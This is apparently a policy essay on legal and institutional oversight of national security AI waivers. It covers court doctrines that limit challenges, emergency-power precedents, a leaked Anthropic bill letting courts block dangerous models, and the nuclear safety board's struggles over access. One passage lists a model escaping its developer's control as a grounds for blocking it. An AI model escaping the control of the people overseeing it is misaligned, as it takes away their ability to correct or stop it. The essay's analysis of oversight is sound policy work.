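Anyone who challenges a waiver in court first needs a legal right that the waiver violated. NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, ends with a clause under which it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. Such clauses are standard in presidential orders, and OMB's civilian memorandum has a similar footnote. If an intelligence agency skipped a test that NSPM-11 calls for, nobody could sue on that ground alone. Courts sometimes hold an agency to its own formal regulations, as Judge Lin did when she found that the wrong under secretary had assessed Anthropic, but a memorandum with such a clause is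 a much weaker basis for a lawsuit. Congress can write an enforceable right into a statute, as it did for the environmental groups in the Portland Audubon case.

A person who sues must also have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they regularly spoke with people abroad whom the government might target. The Supreme Court dismissed the case 5–4 because they could not show that the government would intercept their calls. The targets were secret, so they had little way to show this. Someone whom a secret AI system had put on a watch list would have the same problem.

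The family on the roof has a clearer injury, but its dispute may be over before a judge hears it, and courts dismiss such cases as moot. They make an exception when a dispute is too short to litigate and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. The family would have to show that it would itself probably need rescuing again under the same waiver.

A claim for compensation would not become moot. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but it excludes claims based on officials' policy judgments, and a chief AI officer's choice between more testing and faster rescue is probably such a judgment. The Act also excludes claims arising from wartime combat or from injuries in foreign countries, so it would bar almost any claim over a mistaken strike by the command's drone.

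Secrecy can end a case even when the injury is plain. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it, even though no judge had read it. After the Air Force declassified the report, the daughter of one of the engineers found that it described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. An appeals court still refused to reopen the case in 2005, because an enemy might have learned something about the aircraft from the report.

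Finally, judges tend to accept the government's word on security. Government lawyers most often cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy denied a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, and he lost his job. The federal board that hears civil service appeals concluded that it had no power to decide whether the denial was justified, but an appeals court disagreed. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court 5–3, reasoning that predicting who might endanger secrets is a judgment for the executive.

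*Egan* concerned one employee's clearance, and critics think courts have applied it too broadly. The majority described judges as reluctant to intrude on military and security decisions "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could therefore require courts, in an AI waiver law, to examine the evidence themselves. Without such a provision, judges will probably accept senior officers' account of what the mission needs, as the Supreme Court did in the Navy sonar case.

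### When courts have tested an emergency

Courts sometimes rule against a president who claims an emergency. In 2025, President Trump imposed tariffs on most trading partners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that presidents normally use for sanctions. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* and a companion case that the law does not authorize tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The vote was six to three. The law lets a president "regulate" imports, but according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority distinguished that power from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

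The challengers had advantages that someone objecting to an AI waiver would usually lack. Importers had paid the tariffs and could show the bills, so nobody doubted their injury. Nothing important was secret, and the tariffs were still in force when the justices ruled, a year after Trump declared the first of the emergencies used to justify them. Even so, the Court sent the Learning Resources case back for dismissal because the company had sued in the wrong court, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. The Court could still decide the issue in the companion case.

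The majority also did not need to decide whether there was a real emergency, because it asked what the statute allowed. Judges are most willing to overrule the executive on that kind of question, and drafters of an AI law could write limits that raise it. If Congress let the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive senior review but never operational testing, a judge could tell whether a waiver had gone too far without assessing the threat.

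In an older case, judges examined the emergency itself. In 1931 Governor Ross Sterling of Texas declared martial law in the East Texas oil fields and used troops to enforce limits on production. A federal court heard evidence, found no riot or uprising, and stopped him. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the Supreme Court unanimously agreed that judges may decide whether an official has overstepped the limits of military discretion. But Sterling was a governor, not a president, and it is much easier to check whether oil fields are in revolt than to check an assessment of what a foreign military might do next.

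An article in Lawfare argues that courts should now review claims of emergency more closely, at least where there are signs of bad faith. It reports that in one year Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside the 1977 act as any predecessor had issued in a whole presidency. Looking for bad faith suits a case like the Gulf drilling exemption, where emails may show who thought of the security argument and when. It would do little about a sincere official who badly underestimates how often a system fails. Plaintiffs also need internal documents to prove bad faith, and they get those only if their case survives the earlier obstacles.

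### Making the government prove the danger

A leaked AI bill covers the government's power to block a company's model. In that case, the government would be trying to impose a safety limit rather than escape one. Anthropic had been circulating the draft in Congress when Politico published it on October 16, 2026.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model's release or use. The department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend the model.

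The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who check the models, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

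Anthropic has a reason to want a judge between it and the government. In June the Commerce Department ordered it to get US approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers.

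Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that workplace accidents are an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake about a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He noted that the Labor Department can get a temporary court order against an imminent workplace danger without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to block the model first and argue in court afterward. FISA allows the Attorney General to do something similar.

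Mowshowitz's point about irreversible harm seems right, and it also applies to waivers. Delaying a model's release by a week costs its developer money, but people can't take back a release that helps someone build a weapon. A wrongful strike can't be reversed either. A wrongful pause of the targeting aid can be lifted after a week, though a pause during a battle may also kill people. Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove its case to a skeptical judge before restricting a dangerous model. Under the Pentagon's current rules, one official can waive the senior review required before an autonomous weapon is fielded, and anyone who objects must find the evidence and a court that will hear the case. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the draft's provisions on state law and is willing to discuss the burden of proof.

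### What Congress did with its own reviews

Congress tried to control presidential emergencies in the 1970s. A Senate committee set out to study the emergency President Truman had declared in 1950 and found that three others were also in force. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the old emergencies and, as the watchdog group POGO describes it, set three safeguards for new ones. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress could end one at any time without the president's signature, and Congress would consider ending each one every six months. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House that members were "forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with the problem.

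Congress almost never held the six-month reviews of national emergencies required by the National Emergencies Act. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee met for two consecutive reviews of the Iran emergency in 1979 and 1980. After those, it found no public record of Congress or a committee discussing whether to end an emergency until 2005 or 2006. Under the act, each chamber "shall meet" to consider a vote, but members have treated this as allowing a vote rather than requiring one, and there is no penalty for not meeting.

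In 1983 the Supreme Court removed another safeguard when it held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress therefore needs a joint resolution to end an emergency, and a two-thirds vote in both chambers if the president vetoes it. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress overrode neither veto. By February 2025 members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. It ended the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, after President Biden dropped his opposition.

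The remaining deadlines depend on the chambers' willingness to follow them. A committee has 15 calendar days to act on a resolution, and a floor vote is due within three days after that. In March 2025 House Republicans adopted a rule that the coming days would not count as calendar days for this purpose, Reason (2026) reported. That kept the deadlines from running on votes against Trump's tariffs. The Senate passed a resolution against the tariffs on Canada, but it did not advance because the House had suspended its own power to bring such measures to a vote, according to The Washington Times (2026).

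On February 10, 2026, three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat an extension of the freeze. The next day the House passed *H.J. Res. 72* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) to end the Canada emergency, with six Republicans in favor and one Democrat against (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). The House had taken slightly over a year to hold that vote, and the Supreme Court made it unnecessary nine days later by ruling against the tariffs.

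The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in February that presidents have declared 91 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act and that more than half are still in effect. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 33 that began between 1979 and September 14, 2001. Nine were still in force in June 2026. The oldest, declared during the 1979 Iran hostage crisis, is a legal basis for sanctions, and Trump continued it into a forty-seventh year in November 2025.

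Many of the long-lived emergencies support sanctions that most members of Congress probably favor, so their age does not prove abuse. But it does show that a yearly expiry achieves little when the president can prevent it by publishing a notice. One emergency, which protected payments to Russia for uranium from dismantled weapons, did expire in June 2013, but President Obama had already declared a new one with the same practical effect. OMB's yearly certification for AI waivers has the same weakness.

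### What a notice to the defense committees can do

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of autonomous-weapon waivers, but it doesn't require the committees to do anything in response. Judging by the National Emergencies Act, which requires Congress to meet periodically to consider ending an emergency, a duty to meet would not have ensured action either. Most likely, a few staff members will read each notice and a committee member will occasionally ask about one at a hearing.

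The defense committees have an advantage over the members who were supposed to review emergencies. They write a defense act every year and can put conditions on money for a particular weapon. If a notice described a drone that the command had fielded with little testing, the committees could deny funds for more of them until the tests were done. A president would have to veto the entire act to block that condition. The committees would need to know when the waiver ends, what tests the weapon has had and how it has performed, but of these section 1061 requires only the expected duration.

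Ending emergencies by default would give Congress more power than improving the notices would. Today 34 senators can keep an emergency going by sustaining the president's veto. The Brennan Center proposes that emergencies end after 30 days unless Congress approves them, with another vote for each renewal, so the president would need a majority in both chambers. The *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, would also require Congress's approval.

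The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a similar default for AI. Congress would prohibit certain government uses, and an agency that wanted one would have to describe the system, its safeguards and its authorized users. Congress would then negotiate the terms and pass an ordinary law allowing only that deployment. Gillibrand's bill would create a similar process for autonomous weapons, with a faster vote.

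Requiring Congress to vote to extend a waiver makes most sense for a weapon that the military intends to keep for years. Even then, Congress might let a useful waiver lapse because of an unrelated dispute, like those that have delayed the fiscal 2027 defense act.

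## Can an independent body overrule a national security agency?

No independent body in the United States can overrule the Pentagon on AI, and Congress would have trouble creating one that the president could not control. The closest precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the plants where the government makes and dismantles nuclear weapons. It can only advise, and by summer 2026 only one of its five seats was filled. The EU's market surveillance authorities can refuse a ministry's request, but not for military or national security uses.

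### A board that can only advise

The Energy Department runs the country's nuclear weapons plants and also regulates their safety. During the Cold War it put production ahead of safety, and after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, legislators doubted that it could supervise itself. Congress created an independent board, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, in 1988. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report from Congress's audit office, suggests that Congress was in effect admitting that an overseer inside the department might trade safety for production.

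The president nominates the board's five members, who must be respected nuclear safety experts, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can belong to one party. A staff of about 110 oversees roughly 100 facilities at 10 sites and has inspectors based at five of those sites. Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, notes that the board's authority does not cover the Navy's reactors or the transport of nuclear explosives. It does not cover weapon design either, but the board does oversee the assembly and disassembly of weapons.

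The Energy Department must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary. The secretary can refuse access only to a person who lacks a security clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties. The board must report refusals to Congress twice a year.

When the board finds a problem, it can publish a formal recommendation for public comment. The Secretary must accept or reject it in writing. If the disaster agency worked under this system, its chief AI officer could still waive the tests but would have to answer an outside expert's objections in public.

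The board's clearest success is probably a 1995 recommendation that the department make safety part of planning each job instead of running it as a separate program. The department adopted the idea as policy the next year and then wrote it into its contracts. Contractors must now analyze the hazards of a job and set controls before they start.

The board's recent recommendations have had less effect. In 2021 the Secretary accepted one about which nuclear safety requirements the department should keep or adopt, but in July 2026 the department still owed the board follow-up work. The department rejected another, about protecting workers at a tritium plant in South Carolina from accidents such as a fire after an earthquake. The board then asked for yearly reports on safety improvements at the plant, but it never received the 2026 report.

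### The dispute over access

In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order limiting what the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could see. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that some of these limits had no basis in the law. Congress narrowed the Secretary of Energy's grounds for refusing the board access and confirmed that the board may see drafts and internal deliberations, which it must keep confidential. The department replaced the order in June 2020, and in 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on access.

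In March 2026, Sosson and another senior official revived much of the 2018 position in a memo to field offices. They wrote that the board could review only safety standards already in force, not drafts. They also told staff to withhold anything they thought might be outside the board's authority until headquarters had reviewed the request. The officials had some grounds for caution, because the board is not a regulator and many buildings at these sites are not defense nuclear facilities.

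In an April letter to the Secretary, DNFSB (2026) replied that the law lets the board decide what it needs to see. The memo had cited a clause that excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions but omitted the next sentence, which entitles the board to any information on those weapons that its work requires. The board seems to be right, at least about drafts, because Congress settled that point after the department made the same argument in 2018.

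In its July report to Congress, DNFSB (2026) listed eight outright refusals in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. In one case, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons plants, had approved two permanent exemptions at its Pantex plant in Texas from rules that require a documented analysis of a facility's hazards and the controls against them. The board asked for the technical reviews behind the approvals, and NNSA refused because they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". The board therefore could not assess NNSA's reasons for exempting its own plant, as it was supposed to do.

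NNSA also stopped supporting a board review of the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives while it considered whether the review was within the board's authority. A fault in a tester could send stray current into a weapon.

The day after the board's April letter, Sosson told an audience that the department typically gives the board more than 3,000 documents a year. That may well be true, but the number matters less than which documents it withholds. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada nuclear site.

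The board has also lost its quorum. It needs three members, according to its inspector general (DNFSB OIG, 2025), and it fell to two in January 2025 when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that Thomas Summers left that October when his term ended. Only Patricia Lee remained, and her term ends in October 2027. Officials told GAO that the board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations and hold hearings after a year without a quorum, a point it reached in January 2026.

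Some department officials have cited the board's lack of a quorum as a reason not to answer its requests. Lee replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. The vacancies predate the current dispute. The board has not had all five members since 2017, and it lacked a quorum for nine months under President Biden. The last two confirmations each took more than a year.

An adviser with no power to refuse depends heavily on publicity, and the board is losing that too. According to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, the board has stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it works with the department to review sensitive documents.

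### A commission that can refuse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, can grant or refuse exemptions from its own rules. Under its long-standing test for reactors, an exemption must be lawful, must not present an undue risk to public health and safety, and must be consistent with the common defense and security. There must also be special circumstances. For example, the rule might not serve its purpose in this case, or the company might need only temporary relief after trying in good faith to comply. (President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its rules in 2025, so the wording may have changed.)

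Under the commission's test, urgent need can count as a special circumstance, but it does not replace the finding on risk, as OMB's memorandum allows it to do. The disaster agency could cite its good faith and the short duration, but to pass the commission's test it would still have to show that using the software before the tests were finished posed no undue risk. It might be able to show this if dispatchers confirmed every assignment.

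In the case of the Diablo Canyon plant in California, the applicant was late for its own reasons. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, had planned to close the plant and withdrawn its application to renew the licenses. In 2022 the state, worried about power shortages, asked it to stay open. By then the company had missed the deadline for filing an application that would let the plant keep running during the renewal review. In January 2023 the commission's staff refused to revive the old application. In March they exempted the company from the deadline, provided it filed a new application by the end of the year. Opponents sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the exemption in 2024.

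The commission has no such power over the military. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Defense Department needs no commission license for reactors that the president authorizes for military purposes. The Navy's reactors therefore fall outside the authority of both the commission and the safety board. The office that runs them also oversees their safety, and its director serves an eight-year term.

### Can the president dismiss the members?

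Congress long tried to protect the independence of many commissions by letting presidents remove their members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1935, the Supreme Court upheld that protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

In 2025 President Trump dismissed dozens of officials who had this kind of protection, and members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In March he dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of any failing. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

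On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who answers to the voters for its use and so must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the decision upset more than a century of practice.

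The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now fire members of dozens of agencies at will. The majority treated an agency as executive if it issues binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them on the government's behalf. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at least the first two.

Roberts noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and he left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialist courts such as the Tax Court from removal. The Federal Reserve kept its protection in a separate case the same day. The Court held that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve governor a chance to argue her case, a ruling that *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes as narrow.

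*Slaughter* does not settle the status of an AI body that ruled on the command's radar-hunting drone, because the body would be controlling a government department, not private parties. But a power to stop the Pentagon from fielding a weapon looks very much like executive power, and the president is also commander in chief. A board that only gave advice would have a better claim to protection from removal. Congress can therefore probably protect an AI body's members only if the body has no power to refuse anything.

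A specialist court for waivers might avoid this problem, though the dissenters doubted that such courts could be exempt under the majority's reasoning. Ordinary federal judges, who already serve on the foreign intelligence surveillance court, are safer from dismissal because the Constitution protects their tenure.

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still set procedures, such as a quorum or a supermajority vote that needs at least one member from the other party. But a president who can dismiss that member can still stop the body from acting. Whether this helps the deploying agency depends on what happens when the body can't vote. At the nuclear safety board, empty seats weaken oversight while the plants keep running. If an AI waiver lapsed unless a panel approved it, empty seats would hurt the agency, and the president would have a reason to fill them. The president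 could choose friendly members, but the Senate would have to confirm them.

### Who could review AI waivers?

The Pentagon's operational test office, which Congress created in 1983, already judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Its staff can read classified test results, and its director reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. The president can dismiss the director but must tell both chambers of Congress why. *Slaughter* probably does not affect that requirement. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's plan to rely on this office for autonomous weapons comes largely from a bill by two senior Democrats, which the Republican majority accepted.

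The office would be a good source of evidence, but it would be a poor judge of waivers because its director works for the Secretary, whose department wants them. Hegseth also cut the office's staff by about half in 2025, the year before the proposed two-thirds cut to its budget.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, so it is outside the Pentagon's chain of command. The center, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has tested advanced models mostly by agreement with the companies that make them. It could compare failures across many models, which no single agency can do. But it was not set up to overrule other agencies, and testing a general model would not show how the disaster agency's software ranks a flooded street.

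Congress could also create a new board. In 2024 Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model for overseeing AI in national security. That board reviews counterterrorism programs and can see classified files, but it only advises. Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum. None of the 2026 autonomous weapons bills described earlier would create a board to rule on waivers.

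### Clearance, speed and staff

The nuclear safety board's staff have watched workers take nuclear weapons apart for more than three decades, which is good evidence against any objection from defense officials that outsiders should not see weapons secrets. The greater danger is that the agency uses its control over information to decide what the reviewer may examine. Congress tried to prevent this by letting the board decide what information it needed, but the department still refused the board in 2026. A body that could reject waivers would have a remedy the board lacks, because it could refuse any waiver request that came without the test data.

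A panel also can't vote while missiles are in the air, but many requests come much earlier. How quickly reviewers can rule depends partly on what they already know. If inspectors had followed the drone since its first trials, as the safety board's inspectors follow work at Pantex, they might need only a day to judge a waiver. Reviewers who first learned of the drone from the request would need weeks or would have to trust the command's account.

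Staffing is the hardest of these objections to answer. The safety board has roughly one employee for each facility it oversees. At that rate, a body overseeing the 445 high-impact civilian systems would need almost 500 people, without covering any military systems, and it would compete for them with AI companies that pay far more than the government. It would need far fewer people if it ruled only on waivers, since only one waiver is publicly known. But agencies could then avoid review by reclassifying their systems, so the body would need enough staff to check at least a sample of those decisions.

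Even an adequate staff can be badly led. In 2018 outside reviewers blamed the safety board's poor performance mainly on feuding among its members, and staff morale had collapsed. By 2024 the employee engagement score had risen from about 39 out of 100 to 70, and all the members who served during the feud have left.
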